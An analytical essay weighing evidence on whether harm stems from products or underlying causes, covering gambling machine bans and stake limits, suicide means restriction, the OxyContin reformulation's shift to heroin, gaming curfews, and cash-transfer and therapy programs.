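Governments can change gambling products much faster than anyone can change the people who use them. Since the mid-2000s, they have removed slot machines, cut maximum stakes and legalized betting apps, often within a year or two. Players' personalities, incomes and mental health changed little in that time. If gambling harm comes from the player rather than the product, these changes should have had little effect on the amount of harm.

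### The case for responsible gambling

Academics have made a more careful version of the bookmaker Gala Coral's claim that problem gambling is about the person. It starts from the fact that most gamblers come to no serious harm. In British surveys from 1999 to 2022, between 0.3 and 0.9 percent of adults were problem gamblers, according to *FOBTs* (2022), a post on Velvet Glove Iron Fist by Christopher Snowdon, a critic of public health campaigners.

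*A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer, 2004) set out what became known as the Reno Model, a set of principles for governments, gambling companies and health workers. According to *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)* (Hancock and Smith, 2017), the model assumes that gambling is a legal form of entertainment that may harm a small number of players, and that its social benefits exceed its costs. It also assumes that the individual makes the final decision to gamble, but needs to know how the games work and what could go wrong. Under the model, programs should mainly target problem gamblers and people at high risk without spoiling other people's enjoyment, and companies must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people.

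Well-meant programs can backfire, which is a good reason for the caution in *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2015). The paper points out that when a rule makes gamblers choose a loss limit in advance, some choose a very high one and then play up to it. It therefore calls for researchers to test every measure. It doesn't rule out restrictions, and mentions limits on marketing as one possible use of a responsible gambling program.

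Hancock and Smith accept that gamblers are responsible for what they do, but argue that there are problem games and problem business practices as well as problem gamblers. Information is of limited use to someone who has already lost control at a machine. They could have added that the model assumes gambling's benefits exceed its costs, which is one of the things a government needs to find out.

Industry funding complicates the dispute. Shaffer and colleagues thank several national lotteries and an Australian clubs' association for supporting their project. Although they support responsible gambling programs, they write that these programs emerged partly "to deflect government oversight and regulatory activity". Neither the funding nor the programs' origin shows that the model is wrong.

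Public health researchers mainly object to what the model leaves out. Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2021), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission On Gambling*, support treatment for people at risk, but say that a narrow focus on them draws attention away from how companies design and promote their products. According to the University of Glasgow's *Lancet Commission*, the commission's full report, by Wardle, Reith and colleagues (2024), found that harms such as financial ruin, broken relationships and suicide risk extend far beyond people with a clinical disorder. A person can lose the rent money without meeting the criteria for a disorder, so a small number of diagnoses doesn't mean there is little harm. The report recommended that governments put regulation ahead of revenue and keep the industry's influence out of policy.

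The two accounts are compatible, since a vulnerable person may come to harm only on certain machines. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, reported that in 2018, 12.7 percent of people in England who played machines in betting shops were problem gamblers, compared with 5.1 percent of those who played slot machines. But betting-shop machines may simply attract people who already have a problem, so the effects of changing the machines are better evidence of whether they cause harm.

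### Norway removes its slot machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines in shopping centers, grocery stores, bus stations and other public places. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) describes three later changes. In July 2006 the government banned machines that accepted banknotes, so players had to use coins. At the end of June 2007 it removed all the machines. Mainly from 2009, the state gambling company installed about a fifth as many new terminals, which require a personal player card and limit how much a player can lose.

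The old machines accounted for 45 percent of Norwegian gambling revenue in 2005, or about 5.3 billion kroner. Revenue here means what customers lose, which is stakes minus winnings. Total revenue fell from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008, when the machines were gone and most of the new terminals had not arrived. Revenue from other games therefore rose by about 1.5 billion. Even if all of that increase moved over from the slot machines, more than 70 percent of the money people had been losing on them did not go to other games, although these totals may miss some money lost on foreign websites. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell by nearly 70 percent, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008.

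Surveys of about 2,000 people a year show where players went. The figures are averages from a statistical model of the answers.

| Took part in the past year | 2005–2007 | 2008–2013 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| Slot machines or the new terminals | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign gambling websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
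| Online casino-style games and bingo | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

Some people moved to bingo halls and foreign websites, but far fewer than had stopped playing the machines. The fall in gambling overall is harder to interpret because gambling also declined in Sweden and Denmark, which kept their machines. The Swedish decline was more gradual, though, and gambling rose in Finland and Iceland.

Studies that followed the same people are closer to the ideal check. Engebø and colleagues describe one in which researchers interviewed 1,293 slot machine players before and after the removal in 2007. The players gambled less often afterward and had fewer gambling problems. In another study, half of the frequent players cut down or stopped. Gamblers in treatment switched more often from slot machines to sports betting and internet gambling, according to *Using the Synthetic Control Method to Evaluate the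 Impact of a Land-Based Gambling Ban on Crime*.

The banknote ban alone cut turnover on the machines by 40 percent, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. Norwegian teenagers also had fewer gambling problems afterward. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that the proportion who gambled at least 80 times a year fell about three times as much as the proportion who gambled at least 20 times. The heaviest young players changed most, contrary to the common worry that product restrictions inconvenience casual players while the heaviest carry on.

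### Smaller cuts and temporary closures

South Australia removed 2,168 machines from its venues, and gambling revenue went up. In a survey of 400 people, only 7.5 percent said they had changed how they gambled. The restriction failed, predictably, because taking one machine from a row of ten makes little difference unless the other nine are busy. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* concludes from earlier studies that larger reductions work better and total shutdowns work best.

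In South Dakota, a ban shut down gambling machines for three months. The number of gamblers seeking help dropped quickly and then rose again when the machines came back, though not to its earlier level. A deeper cause is unlikely to have disappeared and returned on the same dates.

*The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) uses two natural experiments in Finland. During the pandemic's second wave, the North Savo hospital district kept its slot machines open while neighboring districts, including Central Finland, closed theirs. The amount people staked in Central Finland fell by about 40 percent compared with North Savo. Some money moved to other gambling in shops and halls, but online gambling showed no statistically significant rise. When the machines reopened, gambling in Central Finland returned to the North Savo trend. The pandemic affected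 both districts, so it can't easily explain the difference.

The second experiment followed individual players, whom Finland requires to identify themselves. When a shop or bar closed its machines in 2022 or 2023, its customers moved about two-thirds of the money they had staked there to other machines, but their total gambling still fell by 5.9 percent. The fifth of players who had staked the most also moved some money to other kinds of gambling, but they too gambled less overall. The main limitation is that the data cover only the state monopoly, while about half of Finnish online gambling takes place on foreign sites. Google searches for online casinos did not differ between the two districts during the pandemic closures, but this is only weak evidence that players did not move their spending there.

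### Britain's stake limits

In April 2019 the British government cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals from £100 to £2. The terminals almost disappeared, and betting shops replaced many of them with another type of machine, category B3. The Gambling Commission's *Industry Statistics* (2020) gives revenue for the first year after the cut.

| Type of gambling | Revenue, year to March 2020 | Change from the year before |
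|---|---|---|
| Betting terminals | £12 million | Down about £1.2 billion |
| B3 machines | £1.5 billion | Up £435 million |
| All machines | £2.1 billion | Down £719 million |
| Online betting, bingo and casino | £5.7 billion | Up £426 million |

About 36 percent of the revenue lost from the terminals reappeared on B3 machines, and total machine revenue fell by about 60 percent of the terminals' loss. If every extra pound spent online had also come from terminal players, the net reduction would be about £290 million, or roughly a quarter of the terminals' loss. The actual reduction was larger, because online gambling was growing anyway, but nobody can tell from these totals how much larger. Snowdon thinks some of the money went online, and notes that revenue from online betting had fallen the year before the cut.

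Evidence about harm is weaker. In the surveys Snowdon cites, the rate of problem gambling was 0.5 percent in the years to September 2018 and 2019, 0.6 percent in 2020 and 0.3 percent in 2021 and 2022. The last figure is based on 11 problem gamblers among 4,018 people, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Snowdon rightly makes little of the fall, which also came two years after the cut, during the pandemic.

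Police calls to betting shops fell 38 percent, from 2,907 in 2018 to 1,803 after the cut, according to *FOBT cuts lead to drop in betting shop violence* by The Christian Institute, which campaigns against gambling. The fall fits the idea that heavy losses on the terminals made some customers violent, but many shops had closed, which would also reduce calls. The Gambling Commission's *Cross venue category B gaming machines data* compares play before and after the cut, but warns against using the data as a full formal evaluation.

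Experiments give some reason to think lower stakes help. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors* describes one that tested three changes to gambling machines. Only a $1 maximum bet showed promise. Players on machines with that limit played for less time, placed fewer bets and lost less money. But *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior* found that players placed more bets on games with a lower maximum, perhaps because cheap bets let them play for longer.

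In 2025 the UK government limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin for all adults from April, and to £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from May. Only 0.6 percent of spins had been above £5, although about a fifth of customers staked that much at least once a year, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. The government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* defined success as a lower average loss per session among people at risk of harm.

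The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the limits. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and sessions of more than an hour fell by 12 percent. However, some companies had changed how they measured sessions, and the number of sessions rose by 18 percent. Slots revenue rose by 12 percent and active accounts by 6 percent, so the average loss per account rose by about 6 percent. Tupikova (2026) reported in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* that online casino revenue rose 14.8 percent to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026.

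None of these averages separates out people at risk. No comparison group kept unlimited stakes, so revenue might have risen even faster without the limits. The Gambling Commission says an official evaluation should produce its first findings by the end of 2026. Until then, the online limits are not good evidence for either side.

### Legal sports betting in the United States

The American experiment expanded gambling instead of restricting it. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed states to legalize sports betting, and 38 have since done so, at different times and under different rules.

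Buri and colleagues summarize two such studies from 2024. Baker and colleagues found that betting grew rapidly after legalization and that households saved less, because bets replaced investments with positive expected returns. Bettors did not cut back on other gambling or ordinary spending to pay for it. This is also evidence against substitution, since a new product that only replaced old ones would have left total gambling unchanged. Hollenbeck and colleagues found that average credit scores fell after legalization, and fell significantly more in states that allowed online betting than in those that restricted it to physical venues.

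The online comparison helps most in judging a root-cause argument. Debt or an addictive temperament might lead people to bet in any state, but neither explains why consumers' finances suffered more where they could bet on a phone. States that chose online betting may still differ from the others in ways that affect credit.

*Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020) examined gamblers' finances in weeks when their betting rose slightly for reasons outside their control, and found no significant net effect on savings and no rise in applications for consumer credit. This doesn't really conflict with the earlier results. The study measured how a slightly more expensive week affects existing gamblers, while the earlier results reflect years of new access to betting and include people who started because a state legalized it.

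### Do limits drive players to illegal sites?

Gambling companies often warn that strict limits will send customers to unlicensed websites with no limits. Harris Hagan's account of the debate over online slots includes the same warning about customers who can no longer stake as much as they like.

Britain's regulator used bank records to study people who use illegal gambling sites. *UKGC Study* (2026) found that 91 percent of people who made repeated payments to these sites also gambled with licensed companies. On the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire, 45 percent of them scored 8 or more, which counts as problem gambling.

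These figures support the industry's argument in one respect. If nearly half of regular users are problem gamblers, even a small shift to illegal sites could do a lot of harm. But the overlap with licensed companies doesn't suggest that limits pushed people out of the legal market. Heavy gamblers may simply use every site they can find. The percentages also don't show how many people use illegal sites or whether that number grew after April 2025.

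Active accounts on licensed slots increased after the British limits, so there was no visible mass departure of players. Some high-stakes players could still have left while other customers joined. A proper test would compare illegal payments before and after the limits, both among people who used to stake more than £5 and among people who never did. The regulator's *Assessment of online games design changes* looked for switching after earlier rules slowed down online slots. It found no sizeable move to any other product, though it relied on revenue data from licensed companies.

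Even the largest measured shift to foreign sites in these cases was small. In Norway, the share of people playing slot machines fell by 17 percentage points, while the share gambling on foreign sites rose by 0.6 points. Norway also blocked payments to foreign gambling companies and, from 2014, offered legal online games with loss limits, which suggests that a government can respond to illegal sites without abandoning its rules.

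It matters who pays for a forecast, but forecasts from both sides of the gambling debate have been wrong. An unpublished KPMG report commissioned by bookmakers predicted that a £2 stake limit would close 4,500 betting shops, while the campaigner Matt Zarb-Cousin predicted only a few hundred closures. By late 2022 about 2,300 had closed, some perhaps because of the pandemic. Zarb-Cousin's forecast was further out in proportion. Estimates of the illegal market deserve the same scrutiny whether a bookmaker or a campaigner commissions them. Readers should also ask whether an estimate counts visits, stakes or losses, since players can stake the same pound many times before they lose it.

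### Information and self-exclusion

The Reno Model relies heavily on informed choice, so evidence on whether information works is a fair test of it. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools* describes a system that rated players green, yellow or red by their behavior and gave them feedback. After 24 weeks, green and yellow players had reduced their betting compared with a control group. Red players had also reduced theirs, but no more than the control group. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* notes that field experiments that told gamblers their true chances of winning have had mixed results.

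Feedback may therefore be useful for prevention, but it seems to do least for the people whom responsible gambling programs are mainly meant to help. The British regulator's own research found that customers did not always feel informed even when information was available, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice*.

Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask a venue or website to refuse them, is a more promising measure. *Self-exclusion* (2007), which builds on the Reno Model, argues that it can be an effective barrier and a route into treatment. It is hard to evaluate because people who sign up have already decided to stop, and many might have cut down anyway. It also blocks access to the product, as a ban does, but at the gambler's request. Anyone who thinks self-exclusion works has therefore accepted that access contributes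 to the harm. The remaining disagreement is about who should decide to restrict access, and people with a gambling problem may not sign up in time.

### When the numbers mislead

Estimates of problem gambling can change because the survey questions change. In 2023 the UK government's *Major reform of gambling laws to protect vulnerable users in smartphone era* put the number of problem gamblers at 300,000. Three years later, The Christian Institute's *Millions in Britain still at risk from gambling* reported 1.3 million. Problem gambling did not quadruple in that time; Britain had introduced a new survey. The Gambling Commission has found that the new survey's list of activities is better at identifying people who gamble online, which may be one reason it finds more problem gamblers. Comparing the two figures without accounting for this change could make it look as if the £2 stake limit had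 failed badly.

Norway's surveys have a different weakness, low participation. Only about 10 percent of the people interviewers tried to reach took part in June 2010, and only 4 percent did in June 2020. This matters less for trends if the same kinds of people refuse every year, but nobody knows whether they do.

Helpline calls depend on publicity as well as on harm. Norwegians were worried about gambling addiction in 2005, and the debate may have prompted calls from people who would otherwise have kept quiet. Calls could then have fallen as the subject left the news, even if nobody had gambled less. A fall in calls is more convincing evidence of reduced harm when other measures of harm fall too.

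The pandemic made much of the evidence from Britain unreliable. Betting shops had to close 11 days before the end of the first full year of the £2 limit, and they were shut for long periods until July 2021. People stuck at home had a reason to gamble online that was unrelated to the limit. The first year is therefore the best comparison, but it is too short to show whether players found substitutes later.

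### How much of the harm followed the product

In Norway, the share of people with at least a moderate gambling problem fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.6 percent in 2008, according to the studies that Engebø and colleagues cite. This suggests that roughly a third of measured problem gambling disappeared with the machines. The studies used the same questionnaire but not identical methods, so the true figure might be a quarter or a half. Either would still be far from the zero we would expect if Gala Coral's claim about the person were right.

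Deeper causes don't necessarily explain all of the two-thirds that remained. Norwegians could still bet on sports, play bingo and use foreign websites, and those products may have caused some of it. The rate rose from 3.0 percent in 2013 to 4.5 percent in 2019 as gambling on mobile phones spread, so some of the harm that disappeared with the slot machines may have returned through another product.

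The deeper causes are clearest among the people who switched to other gambling. Norwegian gamblers in treatment took up other games, and the heaviest players in Finland moved some of their money to other gambling when their usual machines closed, though even they gambled less. A rule about one machine will help these people less than others, so they have the strongest claim to treatment.

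## When restriction fails or a deeper remedy works

People long assumed that a suicidal person who could not use one method would find another. If so, despair would determine how many people died, restricting any one method would save nobody, and a root-cause argument would be right about suicide. Researchers can test this assumption because several common methods have since become less available or less deadly.

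### Suicide and access to means

In the 1950s British homes used poisonous gas made from coal. The gas industry gradually replaced it with non-toxic gas, mostly because the new gas was cheaper. In Sri Lanka, the government removed poisons deliberately. In 1995 the country had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticides caused most of the deaths, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. The government banned several of the most dangerous pesticides in the 1990s, and by 2005 the rate had fallen to 24. It banned three more between 2008 and 2011.

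The table shows suicides per 100,000 people. The British figures come from a systematic review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, and the Sri Lankan figures come from *Suicide prevention through means restriction*. The last column compares the two falls to show how much a rise in suicides by other methods offset the benefit.

| Place and years | By the restricted means | By all means | Benefit cancelled |
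|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 10.4 to 1.75 | 24.15 to 16.15 | About 8% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.21 to 0.21 | 9.10 to 8.16 | About 75% |
| Sri Lanka, 2011 to 2015 | 8.5 to 4.2 | 18.3 to 14.3 | About 7% |

In England and Wales, the overall suicide rate fell by a third, although unemployment rose somewhat over the period. The 8 percent figure may be too low, because other data in the same review show a 28 percent rise in suicides by other means. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* describes a later analysis that found substitution, particularly among women and younger men. In Taiwan, suicides by poisoning fell markedly between 1983 and 1993, with no compensating rise in suicides by other methods.

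Scotland is a better example for the root-cause side. The overall suicide rate fell by only a tenth over 13 years as suicides by other methods rose, though some of that rise may have had nothing to do with gas. In Northern Ireland, gas had caused only about two suicides per 100,000 people. Those suicides disappeared, but the overall rate was much higher in 1988 than in 1964, after two decades of civil conflict. A restriction can't prevent more deaths than the restricted means was causing, and other causes can get worse in the meantime.

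The Sri Lankan evidence is stronger. In 2015 about 940 fewer people died from pesticides than the earlier trend predicted (95 percent confidence interval 574 to 1,389). Suicides by other means rose by 2 percent, whereas they should have fallen too if the drop came from peace reducing despair after the country's civil war ended in 2009.

Some of Sri Lanka's pesticide bans did not help. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 patients hospitalized after poisoning themselves. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, the share of cases that involved pesticides fell by 18 percent, and the proportion of pesticide cases that ended in death fell by 67 percent. After bans on low-toxicity pesticides, poisonings did not fall and a higher proportion of patients died, possibly because people used something more dangerous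 instead.

*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so an obstacle may delay an attempt until the crisis passes. If the government restricts an especially deadly method, people who switch to another are also more likely to survive.

Armies are a useful comparison because they decide who takes a gun home. In 2006 the Israeli army restricted soldiers' access to their weapons at weekends. Gun suicides fell by 70 percent and all suicides by 40 percent, according to *The Airman's Edge Project*. *A military suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Force* (Shelef, Laur and colleagues, 2015) describes a wider program that also included education and supervision, so the weekend rule may not explain the whole fall. But when Lubin and colleagues reported the 40 percent fall in 2010, they found that most of it came from gun suicides at weekends and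 that weekday suicides had not changed significantly, whereas better education should have reduced suicides throughout the week.

Swiss soldiers traditionally keep their service weapons at home. In 2003 Switzerland halved its army and lowered the usual discharge age from 43 to 33, so fewer men had an army gun in the house. Reisch and colleagues (2013) found that suicide then fell among men aged 18 to 43, but did not fall significantly among women of about the same age or among slightly older men. They estimated that other methods replaced 22 percent of the gun suicides that the change prevented.

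Laws on civilian guns have had weaker results. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* compared trends in men's suicides by gun and by another common method, and found no clear benefit from the laws Canada passed in 1991. Gun suicides fell about 1.3 percent a year faster than that comparison predicted, which would add up over decades, but chance could explain the difference.

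*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies. It reports good evidence for pesticide bans and for barriers at places where people jump, and small, less certain effects for gun laws. It rates 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, and the reviews of barriers repeatedly counted the same few sites. Even so, the old assumption that people denied one method of suicide will find another is wrong as a general rule. Some do, but in most of these cases they were a minority.

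### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. Each pill held a large dose and released it over 12 hours, but people could tamper with the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced it with a version that was much harder to tamper with. Patients could take the new pill as before, so the redesign looked like an ideal product restriction that would affect only misuse.

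*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before a new pill replaced the old one, since the new pill should matter most where misuse was most common. Misuse fell by about 40 percent nationally between 2010 and 2014. Heroin deaths had followed nearly the same course in high-misuse and low-misuse states before the change, but afterward they rose most in the states where misuse had been most common. For every percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80 percent of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on overdose deaths.

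In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached the same conclusion from monthly data. Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, one month after the reformulation. None of the seven other opioids the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks turned downward at that time, so a general crackdown is an unlikely explanation. The rise was steepest in states that had both an established heroin market and heavy prior use of oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin. Evans and colleagues found one additional heroin death for every opioid death the new pill prevented.

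*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that after OxyContin was reformulated, some people first switched to Opana ER, a similar legal painkiller, rather than to heroin. When Opana ER's maker reformulated it too, 18 months after OxyContin, another wave of people switched to heroin.

Alpert pointed out, in an article by the American Economic Association, that short-run results might be misleading because the new pill might stop people from starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that would take years to appear. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, looked for this benefit in data up to 2017 and found the opposite. A typical difference between states in earlier misuse (one standard deviation) was associated with 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. First-time admissions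 for heroin treatment also rose more in high-misuse states. Powell and Pacula argue that the switch to heroin enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers then began mixing in fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. This long-run estimate is less secure than the earlier ones because fentanyl reached some parts of the country before others, partly for reasons unrelated to OxyContin.

Not everyone accepts that the new pill was to blame. Alpert and colleagues cite a review noting that heroin use was rising before 2010, but they reply that this can't explain such a sharp turn in that year. In 2020 government advisers concluded that nobody could separate the pill's effects from those of police action against corrupt clinics and the spread of illegal opioids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn't curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020). *Abuse-deterrent formulations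 and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* found less opioid addiction among privately insured patients on tamper-resistant pills in the first six weeks, but this benefit later disappeared. The doubters offer no evidence that the new pill reduced deaths overall.

The root-cause side was therefore right that making this pill safer would not save lives while so many people were dependent on opioids. But the original pill had helped make them dependent. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading users about the risk of addiction, in a settlement of about $600 million, and Powell and Pacula cite research attributing a significant share of the growth in overdoses since 1996 to OxyContin's introduction. This history is a reason to regulate addictive products early, which would have meant regulating OxyContin in 1996, and to offer treatment when restricting them late.

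### What predicts substitution

The suicide and opioid cases differ first in how long the demand lasts. A suicidal crisis often passes within hours or days, while opioid dependence persists, along with the threat of withdrawal. People with a lasting need have time to look for a replacement, which people acting on impulse often lack.

The substitute also has to be close, both in what it does for the user and in how easy it is to get. Heroin acts on the body much as oxycodone does and was often cheaper. Where it was already on sale, more people died after the switch. When a Finnish bar closed its slot machines, its customers mostly moved to other machines, but Norwegians couldn't do that once their government had removed all the machines. Illegal gambling sites are a closer substitute for people who already use them than for people who play in a bar while waiting for a friend.

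A ban's effect on deaths depends on how many users switch to a substitute and how dangerous that substitute is. Suppose a product kills 1 in every 1,000 users a year and the substitute kills 5. If a ban ends all use of the product, it breaks even when 20 percent of users switch, because a fifth of the users then face five times the risk. If more switch, deaths rise, even if most users have stopped. In general, the break-even share is the product's risk divided by the substitute's. When the substitute is less deadly, that share is above 100 percent, so a ban would save some lives even if everybody switched. This is why it made sense for Sri Lanka to ban its most dangerous pesticides first, and why banning the mild ones could do harm.

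Researchers can check these conditions before a rule takes effect, for instance by asking regular users what they would do. In one survey of 153 OxyContin users, taken afterward, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had switched to heroin. People don't always predict their own behavior well, but answers like these from a pilot area would have been a warning.

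### Limits on video games

From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. so that they would sleep. Ten years later, the government decided to abolish the curfew because it had no positive effect and no longer suited the way children played (Bahk, 2024, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). Many had switched to phone games, a close substitute that the curfew didn't cover.

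China went further in November 2019, when it limited players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour in the evening on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the 2019 rule with seven billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion game profiles. The data came from Unity, whose software many game developers use. They counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of a week.

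Heavy play rose slightly after the rule, from 0.77 to 0.88 percent of profiles in an average week, an increase in the odds by a factor of 1.14. Zendle and colleagues don't conclude that the limits backfired, because they had decided beforehand to treat only a factor of 2 as important, and play rose by similar amounts in countries with no such rule. They found no reduction after the stricter 2021 rule either.

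The study could not identify which players were children, as Zendle and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a report from Tencent, China's largest game company, that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4 percent of the heavy players in the Unity data, and every one of them stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.72 percent, a smaller change than the increase that actually occurred. The share of minors may have been higher before the limits, but the study could easily have missed a complete success. It also mainly covers games by small companies, which may have ignored the rule while Tencent enforced it. Total heavy gaming did not fall in this part of the market, but China was not trying to reduce heavy gaming overall. Teenagers could also have evaded the limits by borrowing an adult's account, which is a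 problem for any age limit.

The evidence from both countries covers only whether the rule changed how long people played. Researchers still disagree about whether long hours of play harm children. If the hours are mostly a symptom of loneliness or trouble at school, even a perfectly enforced curfew would do little for the child.

### Violent games and violent crime

The argument that the product was harmless did much better in the dispute over violent video games. After the Sandy Hook shooting in 2012, the National Rifle Association's leader blamed them, among other things. The year before, the Supreme Court had struck down, on free speech grounds, California's ban on selling violent games to minors. The majority also found that the state's research didn't show that such games make minors act aggressively.

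Violent crime in the United States fell by about half between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, while video games became more popular and more realistic. This is some evidence against the claim that games cause much violent crime, but many other things changed in those years. In *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016) used a better test, comparing weekly sales of violent games with crime in the following weeks. If the games made players violent, crime should rise after a popular release. It didn't, and it may have fallen slightly, perhaps because young men were at home playing instead of out getting into fights.

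The evidence on milder aggression is more mixed. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people, and found that those who played violent games later became slightly more physically aggressive. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) asked about 1,000 British teenagers which games they played, and asked the teenagers' parents or carers about their behavior. They found no link between violent games and aggression, and had fixed their analysis in advance so that they couldn't choose the method that gave the most interesting result. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said there was a small association between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but not enough evidence to blame games for violent behavior.

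Defenders of games were right about crime, although a small effect on pushing and shoving remains possible. Violence was no higher in weeks when people played violent games more. That was enough to make their case, so they didn't need to prove that family breakdown or mental illness was the real cause of school shootings.

### Deeper remedies that researchers have tested

Several deeper remedies have good evidence behind them.

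Indonesia began paying cash to very poor families in 2007, on condition that they used health services and sent their children to school. The payments were worth about 10 percent of a family's usual spending and lasted up to six years. *Income Shocks and Suicides* (Christian, Hensel and Roth, 2018) compared subdistricts that had begun to receive the program with those that were still waiting. The annual suicide rate fell by 0.36 per 100,000 people, or 18 percent. The fall began in the first year and lasted as long as the payments did.

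The government had assigned some subdistricts at random, which provides a check. The estimate there was similar, at 19 percent, but it was not statistically significant. The randomized group was too small to reliably detect an effect unless it was more than twice that size. Rainfall provides another check, because poor rains hurt farmers' incomes and were followed by more suicides. The payments prevented about three times as many suicides in dry years as in wet ones.

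The size of the effect is harder to believe. Only about a tenth of households received money, so if nobody else benefited, suicide among the poor must have fallen by 89 percent, to below the rate among better-off people. Christian and colleagues think it more likely that the benefit spread, because one suicide can lead to others. Village heads reported the suicides, and the question's wording changed between censuses, though the results were similar with other measures.

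The program prevented about 1,065 suicides by 2014, at a cost of $672,000 each. That would be very expensive if the program's only purpose were preventing suicide, but the same money also paid for food, health care and schooling. As Link and Phelan argued, a remedy with modest effects on many harms can still be a good one. Sri Lanka's bans prevented almost as many deaths in 2015 alone, in a country with less than a tenth of Indonesia's population. This comparison overstates the bans' advantage because Sri Lanka started with a far higher suicide rate, but a ban also doesn't require hundreds of millions of dollars in payments.

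*The role of cash transfers in preventing suicides in LMICs* (2020), a briefing on low- and middle-income countries, describes a similar result from Brazil. In the United States, Dow, Gody and colleagues found in *Can Economic Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?* that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced suicides not involving drugs by 2.7 percent among less educated adults. An equivalent rise in a tax credit for low-paid workers reduced them by 3.0 percent. Neither policy had a significant effect on deaths from drugs or alcohol, which suggests that raising incomes is a weak answer to the opioid crisis. A deeper remedy can therefore reduce one kind of "death of despair" without reducing another.

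Branas and colleagues (2018) tested whether changing neighborhoods could reduce gun violence in Philadelphia by randomly assigning 541 vacant lots to three groups. Contractors cleared the first group of trash, planted grass and trees, and put up a low fence. They only mowed and cleaned the second group, and left the third alone. Over the next year and a half, gun violence around the treated lots fell by 29 percent in neighborhoods below the poverty line, though this is not an estimate for the whole city. There may have been fewer places to hide guns, and residents spent more time outdoors, but the trial can't show which mattered. Clearing and planting an average lot cost roughly $1,600, and maintaining it cost about $180 a year.

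Becoming a Man, a Chicago program, brought together small groups of teenage boys from poor neighborhoods during the school day. It used cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball out of his partner's fist. Most boys try force, and hardly any simply ask for it. *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reports two randomized trials of the program. While it was running, it reduced participants' arrests for violent crime by 45 to 50 percent and cost less than $2,000 per participant. In the first trial, which followed the boys for longer, the effect on arrests did not last after the program ended, but more of them graduated from high school.

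Both programs changed something close to the violence, and they worked within months. Neither went very deep. Philadelphia did not end poverty around its vacant lots, and Chicago did not repair the boys' families or find their parents work. A politician who says that broken families cause shootings can fairly cite the Chicago trials as a reason to pay for therapy, but not as evidence that a government can mend families.

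None of these remedies depended on dropping a restriction. A permit law for gun buyers and a therapy program draw on different budgets and work at different points, since a teenager can have either anger or a gun without the other. Their benefits overlap, so successful therapy would leave fewer shootings for a permit law to prevent. The number left might sometimes be too small to justify the inconvenience to law-abiding buyers, but only after therapy had worked across a city, not just in a trial.

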